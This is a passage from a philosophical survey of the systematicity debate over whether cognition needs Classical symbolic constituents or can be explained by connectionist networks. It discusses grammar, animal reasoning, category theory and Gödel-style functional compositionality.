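1. A system without Classical constituents cannot have compositional representations.
2. Only Classical systems have Classical constituents.
3. Therefore, a system can have compositional representations only if it implements a Classical system.

A network that implements a Turing machine is not a counterexample to this, because it implements a Classical system. Chalmers replies that the first premise begs the question, since connectionists dispute that compositional representations need Classical constituents. He finds little support for the premise in the paper, and adds that on this reading its long discussion of particular networks would be redundant.

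The charge of begging the question is fair if the premise is meant as a proven principle. But Fodor and Pylyshyn are making an inference to the best explanation, which needs only the weaker claim that nobody has found another way to process relational structure productively. Their discussion of particular networks is then not redundant, because it surveys the alternatives. However, it covers distributed networks very briefly.

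Lormand finds an argument in the footnote that extends the case to distributed networks, where Chalmers had found none. If each circle in Fodor and Pylyshyn's diagram stands for a group of units, a network can have one group without having another, just as it can have one unit without another. But this assumes that different representations use different groups, whereas in many distributed networks they are different patterns over the same units. If such a network can represent "John loves Mary", it already has all the units it needs for "Mary loves John". It still needs weights that let it produce both patterns. Lormand calls finding them a "programming problem", and Fodor and Pylyshyn give no reason to think it lacks a general solution.

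Chalmers identifies nearly the same mistake. He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn assume each concept is represented by its own fixed set of units. In a network that implements a Turing machine, a symbol can appear on different squares of the tape at different times, so no fixed set of units stands for it. Other distributed networks can also vary how they represent an item according to its position in a structure. Chalmers concedes that this only makes compositional representation possible, and that connectionists still have to produce a network that achieves it.

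### Does implementation matter to psychology?

Chater and Oaksford accept that networks are a theory of implementation but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. They think the real dispute is about autonomy, the assumption that one can specify the cognitive level completely without mentioning how it is implemented. Fodor and Pylyshyn think of the mind as a programmer thinks of a program in the logic language PROLOG, which can be understood without knowing which computer will run it.

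One argument against ignoring the machinery is about speed. Neurons are slow, and Feldman and Ballard had estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can take only about 100 steps in sequence. Chater and Oaksford consider adding two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first, until the second is 0. This method always gives the right answer, but it needs a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, which most people can do in under a second. People therefore cannot be using this method. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that neural firing may not be the relevant step. Chater and Oaksford reply that even a limit ten or a hundred times higher would exclude many symbolic programs, which typically need millions of machine operations.

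They also find a concession in Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. Human behaviour often varies by degrees, and people cope with situations that fit no rule exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that such effects may come from rules interacting with "real-valued properties of the implementation". If so, the rules alone cannot explain the behaviour.

The third argument is about everyday inferences that have exceptions. Someone who sees Fred pass the window at nine every morning infers that he is about to buy a newspaper. The inference fails on Christmas Day, or if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A symbolic system would have to state such exceptions in its rules, and the list seems endless. A network with distributed representations gets some of its default assumptions from similarity. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes make it more likely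 to predict that gorillas do too, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns. It can also learn that gorillas are an exception.

The argument from speed rules out some symbolic programs as descriptions of the mind, but one of the others could still describe it exactly. The argument from exceptions goes further, because if similarities between patterns determine which conclusions people draw, a theory that mentions only symbols and rules leaves out part of their reasoning. But Chater and Oaksford support this with a small example about apes and onions, and they admit that network models of such reasoning were still embryonic.

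### Implementing and approximating

Smolensky does not accept that networks merely implement symbol systems, because an implementation has to be exact. Aydede gives the example of a compiler, which translates each operation of a PASCAL program into simpler operations of a particular machine. Someone who knows the program can work out its results without looking at the machine's operations.

Smolensky believes that most thinking has no such exact description in symbols. He distinguishes a conceptual level, where representations mean roughly what words mean, from a subconceptual level, where there are only the activations of individual units. For intuitive processes such as perception and fluent speech, he expects complete and precise laws only at the subconceptual level. A symbolic description of these processes will be incomplete, informal, or only approximate. Symbolic descriptions will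 fit much better when people consciously follow rules, as a beginner in physics does.

Smolensky compares network and symbolic theories to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a ball very well but fails to describe the particles in it, which obey quantum laws. Symbolic theories would similarly be useful within limits but strictly false. Smolensky tries to avoid both sides of the dilemma this way, since symbolic structure can help to explain systematicity while the exact theory of the mind remains a theory of networks. He says it would be "a genuine defeat" for his research programme if networks turned out to be mere implementations of exact symbolic programs.

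His distinction suggests a test. If a description in symbols is exact, we should be able to predict behaviour from it without looking at the levels below. Suppose a network turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary is loved by John" but occasionally puts in the wrong name, mostly confusing names with similar activation patterns. A program that treats names as arbitrary symbols cannot explain this pattern of mistakes, whereas the activations and weights can, so the program would only approximate the network.

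Errors alone cannot settle the matter, though. A conventional computer makes mistakes when its voltage fluctuates, but it still implements its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn can likewise attribute many human errors to noise or limited memory. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network for states that correspond to the program's symbols and steps that correspond to its operations, then change those states and check whether the behaviour changes as the program predicts.

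McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, carried out part of such a test on small networks and large language models. They wrote an equation that builds a representation from fillers and roles, and fitted it to the representations inside a network. When they replaced the network's representations with the equation's output, its behaviour changed little or not at all. When they moved "clever" from one role to another in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

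This is good evidence that the networks use the structure, because changing it has the predicted effect. It does not yet establish an implementation, because the equation replaces only the representations. The original network still does all the later processing, which may or may not correspond to operations on symbols. The match is also close but not exact. Smolensky, who co-wrote the paper, could accept its results without giving up what he wrote in 1988.

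People who agree about how a network works may still disagree about whether it is a symbol system. The philosopher Tim van Gelder counts representations as Classical only if they physically contain their parts. Aydede thinks physical containment is a detail of how a system realises its structure. For him, a system has a language of thought if its representations combine systematically and its processes respond to their structure. Suppose a network can recover "Mary" from its pattern for "John loves Mary", and can respond to her role in the sentence, although the pattern contains no separate token of "Mary". Van Gelder would count this network as an alternative to the language of thought, and Aydede would count it as a new example of one.

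## Are people and animals really systematic and productive?

The Classical argument for symbols rests on claims about what minds can do, which Fodor and Pylyshyn supported mostly with examples they expected readers to accept. Critics have since looked for counterexamples in grammar, imagination and animal behaviour.

### Sentences nested inside sentences

Rumelhart and McClelland based their doubts about productivity on the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". It is grammatical, and we can build it in steps from "The man moved". Adding a clause about the man gives "The man the boy kissed moved", and adding a clause about the boy gives the full sentence, in which the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved. Linguists call this centre embedding, because each new clause goes into the middle of the previous one. The rule allows any number of added clauses,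 but most people get lost after two. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the augmented transition network, a standard type of sentence-analysing program, handles such sentences far better than people do. They concluded that a theory of the mind does not need a mechanism that processes them flawlessly.

Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that an unlimited competence combined with a limited memory would produce the same failures. A reader of the sentence has to remember three people before the first verb, then match them with the verbs in reverse order. Recursion alone cannot be the difficulty, because other recursive sentences are easy. Children can follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", a right-branching sentence that can be extended by adding clauses at the end. To deny that people are productive, Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people cannot process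 any recursive structure, and sentences like this suggest that they can.

But right-branching sentences may be easy because a listener can work out that the dog chased the cat, then that the cat ate the rat, without representing the whole structure. McClelland and Kawamoto suggested in 1986 that recovering such local connections might be enough. Against this, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite questions similar to "Where did the man who owns the cat say he was going to move to?", in which "where" belongs with "move to" at the other end of the sentence. The question is still easy to understand if we lengthen the part in between by adding that the cat chased a rat. A listener who linked only neighbouring phrases could not answer it.

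People can apply a rule to its own output several times and connect distant parts of the result. This does not show that their competence is unlimited, because a large but finite capacity would fit the same observations. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that no argument from first principles can settle whether competence is finite, and defend treating it as unlimited because that idealisation has succeeded in linguistics and in theories of reasoning.

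### Is language systematic?

Systematicity looks easier to establish, since anyone can check that speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, objects that an example or two does not tell us what the general claim is. He starts from a definition by another philosopher, Robert Cummins. A system is systematic if, whenever it can process a sentence, it can also process the variants we get by swapping constituents or by substituting others of the same grammatical category. Johnson turns this into a condition on grammar. For any two expressions A and B of the same kind, and any context C,

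C(A) is a sentence if and only if C(B) is a sentence.

He then finds exceptions among verbs, nouns, adjectives, connectives, quantifiers and names. The table gives his examples for verbs.

| Verbs | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| put, stow | John put his gear down. John stowed his gear. | John put his gear. John stowed his gear down. | Syntax |
| drench, throw | I drenched the flowers with water. I threw water onto the flowers. | I drenched water onto the flowers. I threw the flowers with water. | Meaning |
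| show, describe | Alice showed Martha the book. | Alice described Martha the book. | Sound |

"Drench" and "throw" fit different patterns because "drench" specifies what happens to the flowers, while "throw" specifies how the water gets there. The last pair differs because English mostly limits this pattern to verbs with stress on the first syllable. Adjectives also differ in whether they need a complement. We can say "the basket is full" but not "John is fond". Even the standard example of systematicity fails with pronouns, because swapping the words in "he loves her" gives the ungrammatical "her loves he".

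A defender could reply that "put" and "stow" belong to different categories, and that English is systematic once we make the categories fine enough. Johnson answers with the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook". We can say "the meat boiled", but not "Mary boiled" if we mean that she boiled some meat. We can say "Mary ate", but not "the meat ate" if we mean that someone ate it. "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, those whose object can become the subject and those whose object we can leave out. "Cook" belongs to both. If we put each verb in a separate category, we can no longer explain why "cook" behaves partly like "boil" and partly like "eat".

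If we instead expected two words to be interchangeable only when they belong to all the same kinds, the claim would be true by definition, because a word's kinds together determine its grammatical behaviour. Johnson imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". We could still call its language systematic by assigning "John" and "Sue" to different kinds, even though systematicity is supposed to rule out exactly this sort of gap.

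Johnson's examples refute the general condition, but they are about which sentences are grammatical, whereas the Classical premise is about what people can understand. Johnson deliberately replaced Cummins's "process" with "grammatical", because speakers can make sense of many strings that their grammar excludes. Someone who understands "Alice showed Martha the book" and knows the word "describe" will also understand "Alice described Martha the book", even though it sounds wrong.

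He also attributes whatever systematicity language has to a recursive syntax that combines constituents, and to the way speakers sort new words into a limited number of kinds. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation, so his argument weakens their description of the evidence more than their conclusion that sentences have constituents.

### Is thought systematic?

We cannot inspect the parts of a thought as we can those of a written sentence. Johnson finds only two reasons in the literature for believing that thought is systematic, and he doubts both. The first is that thought resembles language, but a creature's language might allow combinations that the creature could never think. The second is that the systematicity of thought is intuitively obvious, but he considers intuition a poor guide because many people also found it obvious that language satisfies the general condition.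 Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, likewise warns against inferring too quickly that thought has a language-like format.

Some philosophers treat systematicity as part of what it means to have thoughts. Gareth Evans proposed a "generality constraint" in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F, they must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. For example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad and that Harry is happy.

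If this is true by definition, no experiment could show that thought is unsystematic. But we would then face the factual question of whether people have thoughts in this demanding sense. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, reads Evans's constraint as a rule about which beliefs we may attribute to someone together. We need a further assumption to conclude that the person's representations have matching parts.

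Cummins and his colleagues accept that minds show systematic patterns but doubt that these reveal how representations are built. In Cummins's example, anyone who can imagine a scene with two objects can also imagine it with their locations switched. If understanding language systematically requires representations structured like sentences, then by the same reasoning imagining scenes should require representations with a different structure, and so on for every domain with its own structure. According to David Yates's (2012) review of Cummins's *The World in the Head*, they propose instead that a mind can encode a domain's structure in representations that do not share that structure.

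In *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, an early version of the group's argument, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (1999) claim that any complete scheme of representation can explain systematicity in thought, whether or not it is Classical. Suppose, for example, that we give every possible chess position a number. The number has no parts that stand for individual pieces, but anyone with the key can recover the position from it. Because every position has a number, so does the one in which two pieces have changed places. The pattern in what a mind can represent would then reflect how things can be arranged in the domain.

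The weak point is the word "complete", because we could just as easily have numbered only some of the positions. We still need to know why minds have schemes without gaps. Blackmon and colleagues expect the objection that non-Classical schemes are complete only in an unprincipled way. They reply that their opponents can make this objection only if they accept a different kind of representation for each domain.

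Yates objects that if a network's processing responds to the encoded structure, the network implements a Classical system, and if the processing does not respond to that structure, the encoding explains nothing. The second claim is convincing, but the first assumes that only Classical systems can respond to structure, which Smolensky and Chalmers deny.

Imagination also has gaps. Johnson can picture a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but he does not think he can picture the large sphere inside the small box. Yet he can presumably understand the claim that the sphere is inside the box, if only to reject it. Thoughts we can put into words therefore seem to combine more freely than mental pictures.

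The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who had earlier defended the Classical argument with Fodor, answered both Cummins and Johnson in 2009. Martínez-Manrique reports that McLaughlin thinks they miss what needs explaining, which is the lawful psychological patterns in the thoughts people can have. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, even though "put" and "stow" behave differently. Finding other systematic patterns, in imagination for instance, does not explain this one away.

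McLaughlin's reply rebuts the demand for a single definition covering all of language, but it gives no new evidence that the patterns extend beyond the familiar examples. *On begging the systematicity question* (2005) defends the argument against Cummins's charge of circularity. It argues that the evidence that people who can think certain thoughts can also think certain others does not presuppose that thoughts have structure, so connectionist explanations remain possible, though they are likely to be ad hoc.

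### Evidence that does not start from language

Since so much of the case for systematic thought rests on language, evidence from other abilities would help. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, collect such evidence from research on vision, infants, animals and quick, automatic judgement. They mostly set systematicity and productivity aside and leave open whether all the systems they discuss have these properties in full. Instead, they look for six properties that they expect to occur together in a language of thought:

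- **Discrete constituents:** the representation of an object has separate parts for the object and its features, so one part can disappear and leave the others intact.
- **Role-filler independence:** an item stays the same in any role, and a role stays the same whatever fills it.
- **Predicate–argument structure:** the representation applies a property or relation to something, and the result can be true or false.
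- **Logical operators:** there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** the mind can use the representation in many inferences, automatically and without the help of natural language.
- **Abstract content:** a representation can stand for a category, such as bottles, without specifying a shape or colour.

As evidence for role-filler independence, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Alon Hafri and colleagues. Participants searched for a picture showing a particular relation, such as a phone in a cup. They were more likely to respond mistakenly to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. The egg and pan are different objects from the phone and cup, so the participants' visual systems apparently registered containment separately from the objects involved. The experiment did not test whether people can switch the container and its contents,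 but a system that represents relations separately from objects has what it needs to switch them.

Memory provides evidence for discrete constituents. People can remember whether a book was open or closed and forget its colour, or the reverse. They also sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another, which makes sense if the mind stores features separately and has to bind them to objects.

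Research on reasoning shows that whether people accept a valid argument depends partly on its content. For example, people told that all birds fly and that penguins are birds often reject the valid inference that penguins fly, because they know the conclusion is false. This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth argument, which assumes that people who can draw some inferences of a given form can generally draw others.

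But logical form also matters, even when participants are asked only whether the conclusion is believable. They take longer to reject "penguins fly" after premises that entail it than after premises that do not. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that people process logical form automatically. This supports the classical argument's premise as a claim about an underlying ability, but not as a claim about the answers people give.

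The journal published the article together with commentaries, several of them critical. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that three of the properties (discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators) lead to predictions that fit human cognition poorly. In his view, the hypothesis describes what thinking ought to be like. In another commentary, the philosopher Ned Block objects to the evidence from vision. He argues that working memory may place picture-like material in a sentence-like "envelope", and that the experiments detect the envelope. If so, the results are evidence about memory for what people saw rather than about perception itself.

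### What can animals represent?

Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals that can represent aRb can generally also represent bRa. If they were wrong, there should be many animals that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They allow exceptions where an animal responds to a whole configuration that matters to its survival, such as the shape of a predator.

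Other researchers disagree. Martínez-Manrique cites the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Daniel Dennett among those who deny that animals are systematic in the required way. He also cites Antoni Gomila and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that only abilities made possible by language are systematic.

An experiment with honeybees favours Fodor and Pylyshyn. Scarlett Howard and colleagues (2018) trained bees on the relation "fewer than", using displays with different numbers of items, such as two and five. The bees then applied the relation to displays with no items, which they had never encountered in training. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that the bees have an abstract symbol for zero. The result shows that bees can extend a relation to a new case, but not that they can exchange the two things it relates. Tetzlaff (2006) draws a stronger conclusion in *Bee-ing There*, arguing that bees' navigation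 is systematic and supports a Classical theory of their cognition.

Other experiments test whether animals can reason from "A or B" and "not A" to B. In the simplest version, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. Many species then choose the other cup. But an animal could succeed without representing "or". It could think that the reward may be in the first cup and, separately, that it may be in the second, then drop the first thought when it sees that the first cup is empty.

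To exclude this strategy, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) used two pairs of cups with one reward in each pair. If one cup is empty, the other cup in its pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. An animal that only avoided the empty cup would have no reason to prefer any of the other three. Children aged two and a half pass the test with two cups but fail this one, and three-year-olds pass both. A grey parrot named Griffin chose the certain cup on almost every trial of a modified version and did better than five-year-old children. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

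Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the most straightforward explanation is that these animals combine representations of "not" and "or" with representations of where the reward is. Carey, in her commentary, is not convinced by the evidence for logical symbols. She notes that in most species other than great apes, half or more of the animals often fail even the two-cup test after hundreds of training trials. At 15 months, infants choose the empty cup half the time. They succeed at 17 months, but by then they have begun to understand words for "no" and "not".

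In another experiment she describes, 14-month-olds watched someone repeatedly reach for one object, such as a ball, rather than others, and learned to expect this choice. When the person instead reached for whatever was not the ball, the infants failed to learn the pattern.

Griffin's success is hard to explain by mere elimination, but results from one parrot and a few baboons cannot establish that animals in general reason by logical form. These experiments also do not directly test the bet about aRb and bRa.

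The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, whose 2009 analysis Martínez-Manrique discusses, thinks that animals differ in how freely they can recombine representations. Some do so only in response to what they perceive, while others can also represent absent goals and the steps that lead to them. But a chimpanzee would never form most of the combinations that Evans's constraint requires, because they would be "utterly useless for solving any problems that it actually confronts". Camp thinks that only creatures that have language and can reflect on their own thoughts can combine their concepts without restriction. Their curiosity and imagination give them a use for even the strangest combinations.

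Martínez-Manrique goes further and suggests that an animal can have concepts without combining them into a structured belief. Jays remember where they have stored food, so we can usefully say that a jay believes there is food in a certain place. But the jay may represent food and the place separately, without a single representation that has both as parts.

The Classical argument needs only the premise that people who understand one arrangement of familiar things and relations can generally understand others, within the limits of memory. This premise is weaker than a claim about all minds, and none of the objections refutes it. The pattern it describes still needs to be explained. However, an argument from this premise can support symbols only for the kinds of thinking that show the pattern, and it leaves open how imagination, perception and much of animal cognition work.

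## Do symbols themselves explain systematicity?

Even if thought is systematic, symbols may not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a theory must show why unsystematic minds do not exist, and they believed only a Classical theory could. Several critics have since applied the same test to symbol systems and concluded that these fail it too.

### The demand for a law

Fodor and McLaughlin made the test stricter in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), a reply to Smolensky, who had proposed a way for networks to represent structure. They argue that the parts of Smolensky's representations have no causal power, but also that a working network would not be enough. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they ask connectionists to explain "how it could be a law that cognitive capacities are systematic".

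Fodor and McLaughlin object that networks are too flexible. An engineer who can tie a network's ability to represent aRb to its ability to represent bRa could just as well tie it to the ability to represent an unrelated fact, zSq. In a Classical system, a, R and b are parts of the representation of aRb, so they think such a system must be able to represent bRa if it can represent aRb. They conclude that if it is a law of nature that the two abilities go together, the Classical theory explains the law and the connectionist theory does not.

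Chalmers accepts the law for the sake of argument but thinks this is the wrong way to test for it. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and that does not make human systematicity an accident. He takes the law to mean that every mind that develops under normal human conditions is systematic, so he thinks the test should be whether a network would still have become systematic in a different environment. He also offers a parody in which behaviourists reject all cognitive theories because such theories allow conditioning but do not make it necessary.

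On this view, connectionists must identify a property P such that every network with P is systematic, and describe how development leads to P from any reasonable starting point. P might be innate, or development might tend towards it from many different starting points. Chalmers's reply makes the demand more reasonable but does not meet it. He thought that connectionists had identified such a property but had not described how it develops, because psychologists understood so little about development.

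Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argues that symbol systems, like connectionist networks, need further assumptions to explain systematicity. A system cannot form the expression aRb without tokens of a, R and b, but having these tokens does not ensure that it can put them in another order. It also needs algorithms that assemble expressions and take them apart. Hadley thinks Smolensky was unfair to charge that the Classical theory simply assumes systematicity, because suitable algorithms could produce it. But if Classical theorists may assume such algorithms, connectionists may assume suitable weights. Natural selection could have produced either, and once either is in place, systematic behaviour follows just as necessarily. The rules for forming expressions in logic are simple and elegant, but Hadley does not think this is evidence that a law of nature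 forces our brains to use them.

He also doubts the law, citing evidence that children are only partly systematic when they begin to learn language. If he is right, the law holds only for minds that have developed far enough, and the Classical side must also explain how systematicity develops.

### Symbol systems with gaps

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show how easily one can construct a symbol system that is not systematic. Let a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire, and let I(x, y, z) mean that x introduced y to z. A normal grammar would have the rule

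if x, y and z are in {a, b, c}, then I(x, y, z) is an expression.

This rule yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 expressions, including odd ones in which Bill introduces Bill to himself. Now suppose that the grammar has this rule instead:

if x is in {a}, and y and z are in {b, c}, then I(x, y, z) is an expression.

This yields only 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 expressions. They include I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c), so a mind with this grammar could think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. The system is still Classical because its expressions have symbols as parts, and a single process can infer from any expression I(x, y, z), by its form alone, that someone introduced y to z.

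One might object that this grammar treats Ann as a different kind of thing from Bill and Claire. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, describe a grammar that avoids this objection. It can put both John and Mary in either position and can represent that John loves Mary, but not that Mary loves John. For example, a grammar might let John love either person and let either person love Mary. It would generate only "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary".

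A Classical system can also have processes that do not fit its representations. It might write the relation first, as in "loves John Mary", or last, as in "John Mary loves". If it used one convention for some facts and the other for the rest, a process that looked for the lover immediately after the relation would work only some of the time. Phillips and Wilson (2011) point out in *Categorial Compositionality II* that Classical theorists assume a system keeps to one convention, but that this assumption is an addition to their theory.

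Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a Classical system must be able to represent bRa therefore holds only for symbol systems with the right grammar and processes that match it.

### Aizawa's comparison with astronomy

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this criticism at book length. He compares the dispute to the one between Ptolemy and Copernicus, according to Phillips's review (*Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, 2007). Seen from the Earth, a planet such as Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars but sometimes moves backwards for a while. Ptolemy's theory, with the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding epicycles, small circles on which each planet moves while the circle's centre travels around the Earth. In Copernicus's theory, the backward motion follows from the Earth and the other planets circling the Sun.

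Both theories fit the observed backward motion. With the right epicycles, the motion follows necessarily from Ptolemy's theory, yet the theory does not explain it well. Aizawa considers the epicycles ad hoc, meaning that they had no connection to the rest of the theory and were added only to fit the data. He thinks connectionists likewise need an ad hoc assumption to exclude unsystematic networks, and Classical theorists need one to exclude unsystematic grammars. Hadley agrees that the two sides are in the same position, but he infers that both can explain systematicity, whereas Aizawa infers that neither does.

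An added assumption can stop being ad hoc if independent evidence supports it. Phillips and Wilson suggest that the moons of Jupiter could have provided such evidence for epicycles. Classical theorists would similarly need a reason to expect unrestricted grammars in the brain, besides the fact that people are systematic. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, maintains that connectionists have to meet the challenge. Phillips and Wilson (2016), in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, report that he defends the Classical side by saying that Classical systems have only "canonical grammars". Phillips and Wilson object that it is unclear what makes a grammar canonical, other than that it supports systematicity.

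Aizawa's standard may be too strict. He admits that philosophers cannot define a good explanation, so he has to rely on historical examples. Phillips suspects that planetary motion is a poor model for cognitive science. Scientists explain why water freezes, for instance, by what it is made of.

Robert Matthews also thinks much depends on what counts as an explanation. In *Three-concept monte* (1994), he argues that connectionists find the challenge difficult mainly because their opponents accept only the kind of explanation that Classical models can give. In *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity?* (1997), he calls the Classical explanation "little more than a promissory note". He thinks Smolensky's explanation also fails, but is cautiously optimistic that connectionists will find a better one.

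These criticisms leave Classical theorists with a dilemma about what counts as explaining systematicity. If an explanation may assume a suitable mechanism, a network with suitable weights can qualify. If it must derive systematicity from an architecture's general principles, neither networks nor symbol systems qualify.

### Systematic by default

Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that symbol systems can have gaps but point out that gaps make them more complicated. The restricted grammar sorts its terms into two classes instead of the normal grammar's one, and a theorist would have to justify the division. Symbol systems are therefore systematic by default, but networks are not, because they can represent a fact without representing its parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Smolensky himself accepted in the 1980s that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity.

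They illustrate the point with a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store such a small language is probably as a list of four unanalysed items. But if every one of these minds has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why, whereas a rule that lets either term stand on either side of R does. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw a similar contrast between a list and a generated set.

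Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that the minds may store their language as a list. They think we would still need the symbolic analysis to see that the four sentences form a pattern and to explain why none is missing. But if the minds do store lists, the symbolic rule describes the pattern without producing it. Something else must have made every list complete, perhaps the way the minds acquired their lists. In Marr's terms, the rule would belong to the computational level, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about the representations that thinking operates on. This version of the argument therefore cannot show that mental representations have constituents.

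The argument is stronger if the minds actually use the rule, but it still needs a link between the simplicity of a grammar and what develops in a brain. The link might be that learners prefer the simplest grammar that fits what they have heard. They would then assume that a new name can go wherever other names go. Evidence for this preference would give Classical theorists the independent support that Aizawa found missing. The preference could not be absolute, since English speakers also learn restrictions, such as the one that rules out "her loves he". Connectionists could similarly propose that training tends to produce weights that process all names the same way.

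### Universal constructions

Phillips and Wilson want a stronger guarantee than a default. They take it from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Their central idea is the universal construction, which builds a whole family of abilities around one shared component. Each ability consists of the shared component followed by a specific one, and only one specific component will do. In symbols,

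f = F(u) ∘ φ,

where f is any ability in the family, φ is the shared component, F(u) is the specific component, and the circle means that φ comes first.

Phillips and Wilson use the example of representing ordered pairs of shapes. Representing (square, triangle) requires a general ability, φ, to represent two things in order, and a component that puts the square first and the triangle second. Representing (triangle, square) requires φ and a component that puts the triangle first. The two abilities occur together because they share φ.

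The mathematical object here is a product. The product of two sets contains exactly one item for each pairing of a member of the first with a member of the second, and both members can be recovered from the item. No combination is missing, and the theorist has nothing left to stipulate because each combination has only one item. The grammar with three sentences about John and Mary does not give a product, because it has no item with Mary as the lover and John as the beloved. A further condition fixes the order, so a system that puts the lover first in one representation does so in all of them. *A category theory principle for cognitive science* (Phillips, 2021) describes a universal construction as the "best" one can do in the given context.

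The context is also the proposal's weak point, because the construction combines whatever sets it starts with. If we choose {a} for the first position and {b, c} for the other two, the product contains exactly the four expressions of the restricted grammar. This product is valid, but a mind based on it still could not think that Bill introduced Ann to Claire.

Phillips and Wilson would reply that Ann, Bill and Claire are the same sort of thing, so they belong in the same set. They argue that this is not ad hoc, because category theory requires every element to belong to some object, such as a set. But that requirement does not determine which elements belong together. They acknowledged in their 2010 paper that the theory simply asserts this grouping, and in their 2016 paper they called the origin of the context a "new challenge". It closely resembles the old challenge, with an assumption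 about sets replacing one about grammars.

Even if this explanation succeeded completely, it would not show that minds need symbols. Universal constructions exist for vector spaces as well as for sets of symbols, so a network that represents things by patterns of activation could have one too.

Phillips and Wilson also report an experiment that counts against a strict law. Participants learned which coloured shape went with each pair of letters. One letter determined the colour and the other the shape, so anyone who discovered this could predict the answer for new pairs. The sets ranged from 9 to 36 pairs. Participants who began with the largest set predicted new pairs better than chance at every size, but those who began with the smallest did so only for the large sets. Phillips and Wilson think people look for shared structure when it saves enough effort. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply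 that the task tests how people learn arbitrary pairings, and that all the participants were able to think about every combination of colour and shape.

### Conditional necessity

A Classical system must be systematic if it has an unrestricted grammar and processes that can handle everything the grammar generates. Such a system can represent bRa whenever it can represent aRb. The same is true of a network whose weights let it represent any familiar item in any role. To turn either conditional claim into a law about minds, a theorist would have to explain why brains develop that grammar or those weights, and neither side has done this.

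Symbols do have an advantage in simplicity, because a symbol system needs extra rules to be unsystematic, while an arbitrary network needs careful design or training to be systematic. This advantage counts in an inference to the best explanation, but it is a matter of degree. It would be much smaller against a network whose basic way of combining items already let any item fill any role.

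## Can a network represent structure without symbols as parts?

A network in which any item can fill any role would remove much of the symbol system's advantage in simplicity. But such a network would be evidence against the need for symbols only if it were not itself a symbol system. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, that depends on whether its representations physically contain their parts, so a connectionist has to show that processes can use the structure of a representation that does not physically contain its parts.

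### Two ways of building a whole from parts

Van Gelder (1989) used a distinction in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* to show that the idea is coherent, and he developed the distinction further in a better-known 1990 article. A scheme of representation is compositional, in his sense, if it has a stock of basic elements and rules for combining them into expressions. Most familiar schemes, including English and logical notation, are also concatenative, meaning that every token of an expression contains a token of each of its parts, as "P and Q" contains "P".

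A scheme is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its parts and for getting the parts back. The parts need not exist in between. Van Gelder's example is the logician Kurt Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers. Suppose that 3 stands for "not" and 5 stands for P. To code "not P", we raise the first prime number, 2, to the power of 3, raise the second prime number, 3, to the power of 5, and multiply the results:

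2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

1944 can be divided evenly by 2 three times and then by 3 five times, so anyone who knows the method can recover the parts, 3 and 5, even though the numeral 1944 contains neither digit. Van Gelder sums this up in a slogan for connectionists: "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn overlooked such schemes when they assumed that anything non-Classical must be unstructured. He also admits that Gödel's numbers are impractical, and that connectionists had hardly begun to build processes that use the structure in such codes. In his view, the best argument for the Classical side would be that such processes can't be built for the full range of human thinking.

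### Tensor products

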